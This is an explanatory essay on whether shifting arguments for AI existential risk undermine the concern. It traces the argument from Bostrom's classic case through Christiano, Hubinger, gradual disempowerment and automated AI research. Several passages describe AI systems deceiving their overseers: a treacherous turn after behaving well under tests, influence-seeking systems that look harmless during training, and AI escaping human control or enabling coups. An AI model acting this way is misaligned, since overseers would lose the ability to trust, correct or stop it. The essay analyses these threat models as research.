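# Whether the shifting rationale for AI risk concern should lower confidence in it

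## The classic argument for AI risk and the worry about changing reasons

People concerned about AI risk believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A community of researchers, donors and charities ranks this danger among the most important problems to work on. This community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to decide where money and careers do the most good.

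In 2018 and 2019, three researchers sympathetic to the concern about AI risk observed that people had begun to give different reasons for it while still giving it the same priority. Such a change can be innocent or suspect. A town council that defends a new bridge as a cure for congestion, then as a source of jobs once traffic has fallen, probably wanted the bridge all along. A doctor who admits a patient with a suspected heart attack, then finds a clot in the lung on a scan and treats it just as urgently, has learnt something. Both kept a conclusion and replaced the reason for it, so distinguishing the two kinds of case requires knowing what the original argument was and which parts of it people stopped relying on.

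### The steps of the classic argument

The argument for AI risk that most of the community encountered first came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a series of essays, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book Superintelligence (2014). Their versions differ in detail, but the reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. One AI system makes a sudden jump in capability, by redesigning itself or by running on far more hardware, and soon surpasses every other system and every human being.
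2. The jump gives that system a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world.
3. The system has a goal that differs from what its designers intended.
4. It makes a treacherous turn: it behaves well while it is weak, so that tests do not expose the goal, and pursues the goal openly once it is strong enough.
5. Nobody can then correct or stop it, and existential catastrophe is the likely result.

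An AI system could end up with the wrong goal because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making such a system reliably do what its designers intend. In the standard example, a factory owner tells a superintelligent machine to maximise paperclip production, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips. Bostrom supports this step of the argument with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a high level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals give a system the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Together they explain why a goal as harmless as making paperclips could end in disaster.

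A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability well beyond what earlier progress would suggest. Progress can also be very fast and still continuous, if each advance follows from the trend before it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, tries to distinguish the two because people often confuse them. Bostrom's own argument is mainly about speed. He treats the rate at which a system improves as the effort and skill applied to improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of making further improvements ("recalcitrance"). Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, each improvement makes it better at finding the next, so optimisation power rises. *Superintelligence 6*, from a 2014 reading group on the book run by the researcher Katja Grace, gives his conclusion that a fast or medium "takeoff" looks likely, though he does not exclude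 a slow one. Grace added that she did not think the argument held.

### What depends on the jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Tom Adamczewski (2019) writes that Bostrom's book combines three features: the alignment problem as the source of danger, a discontinuous jump in capability, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe is likely. In the paper's longer summary, he argues that the jump is crucial for three reasons: without it, one system may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, a treacherous turn is less likely, and engineers may be able to solve the alignment problem by trial and error.

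Whether the leading AI project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between it and the next one. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, reports that leading projects in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years ahead of those behind them. If capability grows slowly, a six-month lead means little. If it accelerates steeply, a rival that starts only slightly later may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Grace invited to give a dissenting view, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would then be worth ten trillion dollars, which he still called a modest fraction of the world total. A 1,000-fold increase, he said, would leave the team smaller than the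 world's militaries. He thought a 10,000-fold leap was conceivable but unlikely, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional among technologies unless change was very rapid. Christiano raised this objection in October 2014, the year the book was published, so doubt about the jump is about as old as the book.

If AI capability rose gradually across many systems, operators would have warning of a treacherous turn. Some of the weaker systems would also have wrong goals and would be bad at hiding them, so they would let the goals show or try to deceive their operators and fail. A reader's summary posted beneath *A shift in arguments for AI risk* makes this point. A sudden jump removes the warning, because no system of intermediate skill exists long enough for anyone to catch it. Engineers also need this intermediate period for trial and error, in which small accidents happen and they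 repair the causes.

That last inference is open to challenge, because visible failures help only if people can agree on a fix and the fix works. Another commenter there agreed that slower progress makes the problem easier but disputed how slow it needs to be. He was confident only about a transition lasting some 200 years. On a shorter timescale, he could picture years or decades of worsening accidents, bitter political disagreement over the remedy, bans in some countries and acceleration in others, and then a catastrophe.

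A system that improves slowly can have a goal its designers did not intend, just as one that improves quickly can. So a person could consistently stop expecting a sudden jump in capability and still worry about alignment, but they would need a new explanation of how a wrong goal leads to catastrophe when people have time to notice it.

Readers dispute how far Bostrom relied on a jump in capability. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* treats a very rapid takeoff as his major argument for a decisive strategic advantage, whereas Grace's notes also list slow diffusion of ideas, regulation and the ease of staying ahead among the things that could widen a leader's gap. His story of the treacherous turn gives some support to the less dramatic reading. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, sets the story over years and decades of gradual improvement.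 Driverless vehicles and military drones have occasional accidents, engineers make them smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a more general system in a closed environment, raise its intelligence by degrees, find it more and more cooperative, and release it. The system's behaviour then changes abruptly, but the capability behind it may have grown step by step. However, Bostrom does go on to imagine a system too strong for anyone to resist, and that strength would be harder to reach in a world of many comparable systems.

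### Three conclusions that people run together

Someone who says the case for AI risk has weakened might be denying that catastrophe is likely, that AI risk is one of the most important problems to work on, or that more work on it would be worthwhile. Some of these claims require a stronger argument than others.

Even the strongest of these arguments has bolder and more careful versions. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) describes Bostrom's conclusion as a default outcome of "(very likely) doom". *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal reconstruction of the book's central argument, gives a milder thesis, that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of one. Refuting the first version does not refute the second. Strong claims also persist in later work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025),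 a research agenda, says the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of catastrophe, and lists misuse, great-power war and authoritarian lock-in as sources of danger alongside loss of control.

AI risk can be a top priority even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives the jump a 10 per cent chance, and gives catastrophe a 30 per cent chance if the jump occurs. The risk by this route is 3 per cent, and a 3 per cent chance of extinction could easily top her list of problems. If new evidence then leads her to cut the chance of a jump to 1 per cent, the risk by this route falls to 0.3 per cent. Whether AI still tops the list depends on what else is on it and what anyone can do about each problem. Whether one more researcher would be worth having is a separate question that depends largely on how many there already are.

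Adamczewski distinguished three attitudes among people who care most about the long-term future. Some prioritise AI because they think a discontinuity is probable. Some have reasons that do not involve a discontinuity. Others prioritise AI because a discontinuity is possible and they see no other plausible way to influence the far future, so its exact probability hardly matters to them. A reader of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* thought he had left out a common position. The reader's impression was that many people consider a discontinuity less than 50 per cent likely, perhaps very unlikely, but still worth preparing for, and would turn to other problems if the probability fell much further. The reader also noticed that outsiders tend to assume that people who work on existential risks think them likely, when most seem to think them unlikely but enormously important. If that is right,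 many people who appear stubborn have given up a claim about how likely a risk is but still hold that it should be a priority.

### The first warnings

The worry got its name in London in 2018 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel described a field that had high standing in the movement but still received a small share of its resources. About 5 per cent of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading grant-maker, went to AI risk, and most respondents to community surveys did not rank AI first. But career-advice organisations often recommended AI work as especially promising, and many people were considering changing careers to do it.

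Garfinkel first considered the argument that people should work on AI because it will matter enormously. He agreed that it will matter but denied that the conclusion follows. An Englishman of 1780 who foresaw the industrial revolution could probably have done very little to make it turn out better for people today. A person needs leverage, meaning some outcome that could go either way and will last once settled. He then examined three more specific cases. The first was instability, such as a war between great powers brought on by competition over AI. The second was lock-in, where an early decision about AI's design or governance fixes something for a very long time. The third was accidents, which is where the classic argument belongs.

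Instability is an example of structural risk, a term writers on AI use for harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and the balance of power among actors, without an accident or a malicious user. Garfinkel found the risk of instability plausible and badly under-researched.

He was more critical of the classic argument. The published case consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and nearly all of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hardly anyone had criticised it in detail. He doubted that one system's capability would jump massively. He also thought the paperclip story had the order of events backwards, because machine learning engineers usually supply a goal or some form of feedback first, and the system becomes capable through training on it. He did not see the subtlety of human preferences as an obvious obstacle either, since machines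 had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can specify exactly. He warned his audience that he was not a technical researcher and that none of these points was decisive.

Near the end, Garfinkel introduced the term "justification drift". He said it would be a "potential check engine light" if the community's interest in AI stayed constant while the reasons for it changed. Such a change would be a reason to examine the concern about AI, but wouldn't prove it mistaken. Garfinkel feared that the cause might be motivated reasoning, in which the wish to reach or keep a conclusion steers the reasoning, and he thought the community's social life might encourage it.

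The speaker's warning in the talk was conditional. When a questioner asked whether he had seen any such drift, he said he had, to some extent, including in himself. Concern about existential accidents had first drawn him to AI, but he now gave more weight to instability. He had also met technical researchers who used to worry about an intelligence explosion and still feared accidents, but for reasons that did not depend on a single massive jump. He acknowledged that his own change might have been perfectly sensible. His evidence was introspection and some conversations, and he did not quantify how much confidence anyone should lose.

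The term soon appeared in the comments on the transcript, where a reader used it against a defender of the classic argument. The defender had said that the argument needs only an AI whose values differ from human values, not one that misunderstands an instruction. The reader asked why, if so, writers had made so much of the complexity of human values, and said that this sounded "a bit like justification drift". The exchange shows how easy the charge is to make, because removing an unnecessary premise from an argument is a normal revision but can look like a retreat to an outsider.

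Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about work on AI safety and governance. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were doing it with very long-term effects in mind, and he thought a plausible route to influence put the field "head and shoulders" above most alternatives. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he still supported expanding the field. But he wanted much better analysis of the arguments before he would tell people doing other good work to switch on the grounds that AI mattered most by a large margin.

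Richard Ngo (2019) raised a similar worry that January in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, after attending a conference on beneficial AI where he was struck by the variety of reasons people gave for their concern. He listed six arguments, any one of which a person could believe without the others. The first was the classic argument. The second was that it is difficult to get a system to adopt a chosen goal, even when its designers know exactly what they want. The third concerned prosaic AI, meaning advanced AI built by scaling present methods, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. Such systems might come to run the economy, competition would punish any firm or country that slowed down to align them, and control would gradually pass to machines that do not share human values. The fourth was that no human can be relied on to keep good values if given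 absolute power for long enough. The fifth was mostly about misuse risk, the harm people do by deliberately using AI for destructive or oppressive ends, such as new weapons or permanent totalitarian rule. The sixth and most general was that anything with effects as large as AI's deserves study. AI Impacts later published a longer list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

Commenting on his own list, Ngo wrote that having many arguments for a claim usually makes it more likely, but that one strong argument is worth more than any number of weak ones, which are easy to invent. He therefore took the proliferation of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He added that it is a warning sign of motivated thinking when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change.

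That passage combines two observations, that a field holds many arguments at once and that it replaces old arguments with new ones. A conference is good evidence only of the first, because sixty people with six reasons among them may each have kept their own reason for a decade. Ngo also gave a counterargument, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, a person could have feared deliberate use, accidental use, a chain reaction much larger than expected, or political upheaval. A campaign against the bomb in the 1930s might have been as divided in its motives as AI safety was in 2019, and its central concern would still have been sound. Ngo concluded that the community was still confused about the problem it faced. He called for more public writing, with explicit scenarios for how people would deploy AI and how it could do harm, and for research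 agendas that state their assumptions. Readers began to dispute the warning sign within hours.

Adamczewski wrote his document in February 2019 at the Governance of AI Programme, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He published it unrevised on 25 May, "despite significant flaws", because he was about to start a new job. It was the most systematic of the three treatments. Adamczewski compared the newer arguments with Bostrom's feature by feature, whereas Garfinkel had offered a warning and Ngo a list. He found that proponents of the newer arguments had generally worked them out in less detail. In his summary he asked members of the community to make clear which arguments actually moved them, so that others could judge the strength of the case, choose between strategies, and avoid misunderstandings with sceptics and sympathetic outsiders. He did not accuse anyone there of motivated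 reasoning.

The three accounts are not independent. Ngo cited Garfinkel's London talk in his list of arguments. Adamczewski thanked Ngo for help with earlier drafts and wrote that many of the ideas in his document were originally Garfinkel's. None of the three had surveyed the community or followed the same people over time. Their agreement is good evidence that well-placed insiders noticed the change of reasons, but much weaker evidence of how many people had changed their minds.

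## How the reasons given for AI risk changed, 2014 to 2026

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski grouped the newer arguments by which earlier assumptions they dropped. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace did not assume a sudden jump in capability but still treated the alignment problem as the source of danger. Other writers relied on neither assumption and worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would gradually destroy things people value. Researchers have since developed some of these arguments in detail and added others. In 2025 and 2026, rapid self-improvement also became a prominent reason for concern again, in a different form.

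### Losing influence without a sudden jump

Christiano and Grace were concerned with the gap between AI systems and people, not the gap between the leading system and the next one. They argued that if AI systems together hold most of the power and do most of the thinking, their goals will determine the future even if no single system is ahead of the rest. Unless people solve the alignment problem before such systems spread through the economy, human values will eventually lose prominence. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace seemed agnostic about whether this would count as an existential risk.

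Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described how an AI catastrophe might happen. It appeared in March, a month after Adamczewski wrote his document, so Adamczewski was judging earlier statements of the argument.

The first half of the post is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which work. This trial and error doesn't work for advising Bob on whether Alice would make the country better, because no quick result shows whether the advice helped. Machine learning allows trial and error on a huge scale, so it will improve persuasion much faster than it improves advice.

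Institutions have the same problem. If automated systems ran a police force to minimise complaints, they might suppress the complaints, hide the force's failures and create a false sense of security. Companies pursuing profit would manipulate their customers and capture their regulators. For a while, people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the institutions would become too complicated for people to correct by reasoning, and the corrections would have to be left to automated trial and error as well.

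Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In the long run, present human values would be one fairly weak force among many.

In the classic argument, a sudden jump leaves engineers no time for trial and error. In Christiano's story they have the time, but trial and error causes the trouble because it optimises whatever people can measure.

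The second half of the post is about AI systems that seek influence. Engineers train a system by trying a vast number of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. If one of these is a plan for gaining influence, a system that understands its situation will score well in training because doing so helps it gain influence. Training will then keep that plan as readily as the behaviour the engineers wanted. If the engineers test whether systems seem well behaved, they will favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved.

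Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He thought it very plausible that training would do so by default and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time, even if engineers tried hard to prevent it. One reason for hope was that engineers modify successful systems gradually, so they may get something roughly right before any system is sophisticated enough to seek influence in this way.

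At first, influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. A few would fail conspicuously, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. People would understand the danger in general terms but find it hard to measure and expensive to reduce. If people were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack, many automated systems might fail together, so badly that society could not recover. Influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. This is a treacherous turn by many systems, none of which needs a decisive strategic advantage of its own.

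Christiano still expected both problems to be worse if progress was fast. He said that with a fast enough takeoff, events would look more like the stereotyped picture, in which one AI system takes its creators by surprise. His argument no longer depended on a sudden jump, but he had not ruled one out. He also said that none of the concerns in the post was new.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people could not simply reverse course. Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs together are powerful enough to stop them.

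Adamczewski mainly doubted arguments of this kind because they did not explain why people couldn't correct the misalignment early, while the systems were still weak. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that people may see that an early system is misaligned and still find it hard to fix. He added that they may also keep using it, because a weak system can be "aligned enough" to be useful. For instance, a company may know that its automated sales agent sometimes misleads customers and still earn more with the agent than without it.

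Shah's reply shows that early correction could fail, not that it will. He expected people to handle the problem if it arose, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity. He thought nobody had a concrete account of why the failure would not happen or how people would fix it, and he wanted one before he could be confident that AI would turn out well.

Shah was most persuaded by the argument that AI will have a very large impact, so it is worth working to make that impact good. Garfinkel had criticised this argument in London because it doesn't identify an outcome that early work could permanently change. Shah considered misalignment without a jump a particularly important case of his general argument, and it may be such an outcome.

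### Misuse, war and competition

AI can also do harm while working as its designers intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI pointed out that policymakers and analysts usually divided the risks of AI into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. They thought this division left out structural risk. One of their examples was the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but according to a prominent though disputed interpretation, the system's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war.

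A risk is structural if better behaviour by any one person would leave it about as high, because other people would be under the same pressures. By contrast, a more careful engineer could prevent many accidents, and a criminal without access to the technology could not misuse it.

Some apparent accidents also have structural causes. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

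The three remaining arguments that Adamczewski examined each fit under misuse or structure. The misuse argument requires only a capable tool and someone who wants to do harm with it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned fake videos for political disruption, automated phishing, and drones used as mobile bombs. Such attacks could be terrible, but they would not permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Adamczewski also considered whether AI could help totalitarian regimes last. Dafoe (2022) later described how a society might come under such a regime. In this scenario, workers' share of income falls, which weakens the relative equality on which democracy depends, and communication filtered by AI leaves the public more divided and easier to manipulate. These and other shocks could then destabilise society and give rise to radical alternatives. The resulting regime would count as an existential catastrophe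 if nobody could ever overthrow it, but probably not if it fell after a century.

The argument that AI could lead to great-power war also doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, or even taking part in the fighting. Nuclear deterrence works as long as each state can retaliate after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI could undermine this by helping a state collect and process enough data to find its rival's hidden missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the scenario deserved careful attention but said its plausibility remained to be seen.

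A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* linked this family of arguments to the classic one, writing that arms races over AI presuppose that people expect a sudden jump in capability to reward whoever moves first. The jump need not happen, because two governments that both wrongly expect it have the same reason to race. So someone who doesn't expect a jump may still need other people's belief in it to explain the danger.

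Adamczewski's last argument was that AI might intensify competition until it erodes things people value. Several companies or states might all prefer to move carefully, but each could get ahead by giving up some safety, privacy or leisure, and any that refused would lose ground. The Uber engineers' decision about the brake is a small example. Over a long period, anything that doesn't help someone compete could disappear. How bad this would be depends on what disappears and on whether the competitors could ever agree to stop.

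Adamczewski asked why misuse, war and competition should be problems for AI in particular, when any important technology might cause them. Vold and Harris (2021) made a related point in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, which surveyed the arguments using Zwetsloot and Dafoe's categories. It put loss of control under accidents, an AI arms race under structure and weapons under misuse. Vold and Harris gave most of their attention to loss of control because they considered it new with AI, whereas arms races and weapons have much in common with the dangers of nuclear technology.

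A danger is no smaller because several technologies contribute to it. But someone who ranks AI above other problems because of, for example, the risk of war has to show that AI adds more to that risk than other causes do, or that people can do more about AI's contribution. Someone making the classic argument doesn't have to make this comparison, because only AI could develop its own goals and pursue them against everyone.

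### Which premises the newer arguments keep

The table compares these arguments with the main premises of the classic argument. Christiano's two stories have separate rows because only the one about influence-seeking systems includes a treacherous turn.

| Argument | Needs a sudden jump? | Needs one system or actor far ahead? | Needs misaligned AI? | Needs a treacherous turn? | Harm predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
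| Classic argument | Yes | Yes, one AI system | Yes | Yes | Existential catastrophe, as the likely result |
| Measurable goals displace human intentions | No | No | Yes | No | Lasting loss of human influence; proponents left open whether to call it existential |
| Influence-seeking systems | No | No; many systems together are too strong to remove | Yes | Yes, by many systems | Complete loss of human control |
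| Misuse | No | No | No | No | Usually less than existential; permanent totalitarian rule is an exception |
| Great-power war | No, though states may race because they expect one | No | No | No | Very large, but rarely existential |
| Value erosion from competition | No | No | No | No | Gradual loss of what people value; extent unclear |

The classic argument also has more premises than any of the others, so it can fail in more ways. On that count alone, the newer arguments should be easier to defend, but most of them also reach a weaker conclusion. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski wrote that the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. For someone who ranks problems by their effect on the very long-term future, a war that kills a hundred million people and is followed by recovery matters much less than extinction.

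Vold and Harris support this assessment about war. They report that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war fairly unlikely, and that if it happened, the cause would more probably be later effects, such as uninhabitable land and scarce resources, than the explosions themselves. They apply the same distinction to AI, which they judge even less likely to kill everyone directly than to cause extinction indirectly. But they decline to assign probabilities, because an existential catastrophe has no precedents from which to estimate them.

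Shah's summary was blunter than Adamczewski about the newer arguments' lack of detail. Shah wrote that nobody had made any of them in great detail and that they were scattered over a few blog posts. Bostrom, by contrast, had written a book. A short argument may be sound, but a critic has less to test if its steps are missing.

Two years after Adamczewski's document, Vold and Harris found that hardly anyone had set out the structure of the classic argument explicitly, even though Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had written book-length defences of it. They supplied a version with four premises. The first two are that it is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence, and that people may be unable to control it. The other two rest on Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Together the premises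 imply only that it is possible to build AI systems that pose an existential threat. Concluding that catastrophe is likely requires further argument about what people will build and how they will respond to early failures. Adamczewski found gaps in the newer arguments on these same points.

### Arguments since 2019

Within weeks, in June 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues supplied some of the missing detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a long technical account of how a system could acquire goals during training. Engineers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system until the scores are high. The resulting system may pursue a goal, but several goals could have produced the same scores, so its goal may not be the one the engineers intended. A system that understood it was in training might also behave well to avoid further adjustment.

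This account changes how the misaligned goal comes about. In the paperclip story, the factory owner asks for the wrong thing, but Hubinger and colleagues describe how engineers could specify exactly what they want and still get a system with a different goal. Garfinkel's objection to the order of events in the paperclip story is also much weaker here, because goals and capabilities develop together in training. The conclusion about misalignment is the same, but machine learning researchers could investigate this mechanism.

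The main argument on AI Impacts' list has the same structure. Its premises are that people will build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, that they will not work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and that the systems will be competent enough to gain the power they need. The conclusion is that AI systems will control most of the future and direct it in ways that conflict with people's long-term interests. None of these steps involves a jump or a single dominant system. The list also includes objections, including that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have bad goals.

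Gradual Disempowerment (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea that people could lose their influence slowly. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them do so. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each does what its owner asks. Christiano's story about measurable goals is similar, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on people becoming unnecessary. They also called a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, whereas Adamczewski had found Christiano and Grace undecided about that label.

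Concern about misuse also grew to include AI-assisted coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, considered how a small group might use AI to take over a country. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. Leaders who could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them would no longer face that obstacle. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. The argument keeps the decisive strategic advantage from the classic case but gives it to people whose AI obeys them. In a later interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson extended the concern to relations between countries. He warned that the United States might come to control almost all of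 the most powerful AI systems, and that other states would then depend on those systems for their security.

These arguments now coexist. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's misuse, accidents and structure, although the systemic category is mostly about effects on society such as lost jobs. Loss of control, the central concern of the classic argument, is listed as one of several kinds of malfunction. A broad official survey would be expected to cover every serious risk, so the report's breadth is little evidence of which argument any particular author finds persuasive.

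### Rapid self-improvement returns

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the shift that Adamczewski described. Vold and Harris trace it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could do the same. They note that by 2021 some writers had come to think that AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage without such an explosion. They also record doubts that one would happen. The philosopher David Chalmers listed possible obstacles, including a shortage of the resources that upgrades require, and Bengio speculated that every kind of intelligence might run into a "wall-of-complexity".

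*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, treats an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and therefore argues for many kinds of preparation. It says that people can't always leave the resulting problems to future AI systems, and that aligning those systems is only part of the work. Rapid self-improvement is therefore a reason to worry about some of the same dangers that earlier writers had raised without relying on it.

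In 2026 companies began to publish figures. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its AI system Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits in early 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so this figure alone does not show that AI was doing most of the work of improving AI.

On 28 September, 22 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026). They included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper cited a newer figure from Anthropic, which reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI had reported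 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. These are the companies' own measurements, and Anthropic said it had used its own models to rate the work.

Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems today. The argument is that if AI systems could do the same work, a company could run many copies at once, adding the equivalent of millions of researchers. The copies would help build better systems, which would be better researchers, and so on.

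Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much additional research achieves. The paper measures this by *r*, the returns to research effort, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a detailed account in the Chinese financial press. When *r* is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to make the next round faster.

A simple model shows why 1 is the threshold. Let *E* be all the research effort so far, and suppose the quality of AI software is proportional to *E* to the power *r*. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the effort they add each month is also proportional to *E* to the power *r*. When *r* is 1, *E* doubles at regular intervals. When *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 87 per cent as long as the one before, and when *r* is 1.9, about 54 per cent. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one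 before.

According to 董, the paper cites central estimates of returns to research between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If those returns continued after full automation, the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half. This calculation assumes that AI can do all of the research, and it applies past returns to conditions nobody has observed. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the authors consider an intelligence explosion uncertain. Limited computing hardware, research tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it.

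The calculation resembles Bostrom's division of optimisation power by recalcitrance, since a high *r* means that further improvements stay relatively easy to find. But the classic argument was about one system outgrowing the rest. In the 2026 version, a large number of AI systems doing research speed up the work of a whole company, and several companies may go through this at once. Progress could be extremely fast without any discontinuity, and people could foresee it to some extent, since a company can measure how much of its research AI performs.

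Still, very fast progress can have some of the same consequences as a sudden jump. If a year's progress takes five weeks, engineers have far less time to learn from small accidents before much stronger systems arrive. A short lead also becomes more valuable, because a company three months ahead of its rival would be ahead by about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Christiano had allowed for this case in his post, writing that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

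InfoCom lists three dangers from the paper. First, AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt, which could lead to harms such as pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and upheaval in the labour market. Second, people could lose oversight of automated research, and powerful systems could permanently escape human control. Third, a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state, and even the prospect of this could start an international conflict. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (최, 2026) reports the paper's warning that, in the extreme case, humanity could lose control of AI and die out.

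In the paper, rapid self-improvement leads to several different harms, whereas in the classic argument a jump in capability is one step towards a single outcome. A reader who thinks misalignment unlikely could accept the paper's reasoning about speed and still fear a concentration of power or a war.

Other writers have made the connection with war explicit. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that automated research would speed up military technology and remove some of the conditions that now keep the peace. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines how China might respond if it expected the United States alone to develop superintelligent AI. It argues that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, and that an intelligence explosion could give the country that went through it a decisive strategic advantage. It adds that a one-week lead would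 not determine whether the advantage was decisive, because that depends on the size of the gap in capabilities. In 2019, Adamczewski described the danger of great-power war as an argument that did not crucially rely on a discontinuity, but these later versions rely on very fast progress, or at least on governments expecting it.

According to 董, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion had been around for a long time, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe one could happen soon.

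## Whether people changed their minds or the community changed its members

A community's reasons can change even if no member's reasons do, because people leave and newcomers bring their own arguments. Motivated reasoning happens within a person, so to show that people who worry about AI are engaged in it, a critic has to find individuals who lost one reason and adopted another.

When Ngo first posted his six arguments, his warning about changing reasons applied to individuals. Wei Dai, who had taken part in AI safety discussions from the early days, soon objected that this was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and other early advocates. Ngo then rewrote the sentence to apply to a field's conclusions.

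### Three explanations for the change

Wei Dai objected that many of the supposedly new concerns were already present in the early writing. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Wei Dai took this as a sign that Yudkowsky already worried about flaws in human values, which is Ngo's fourth argument. Early writers had also hoped for a "singleton", a single authority over the whole world. Wei Dai said they wanted one partly because they expected an intelligence explosion in one place, and partly because some of them, including himself, feared that competition among many AI systems would end badly whatever anyone did. This fear is close to Ngo's third argument, about prosaic AI.

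Wei Dai conceded that people had perhaps not written up these arguments as clearly, or stressed them as much, as the argument about a single AI pursuing the wrong goal. Most people joined the community after reading its most prominent arguments, so someone who arrived in 2014 through *Superintelligence* would have met mainly the classic argument, whatever else its proponents had in mind. But his examples show that some early advocates had several reasons for concern from the start, so they may have changed what they talked about without changing what they believed.

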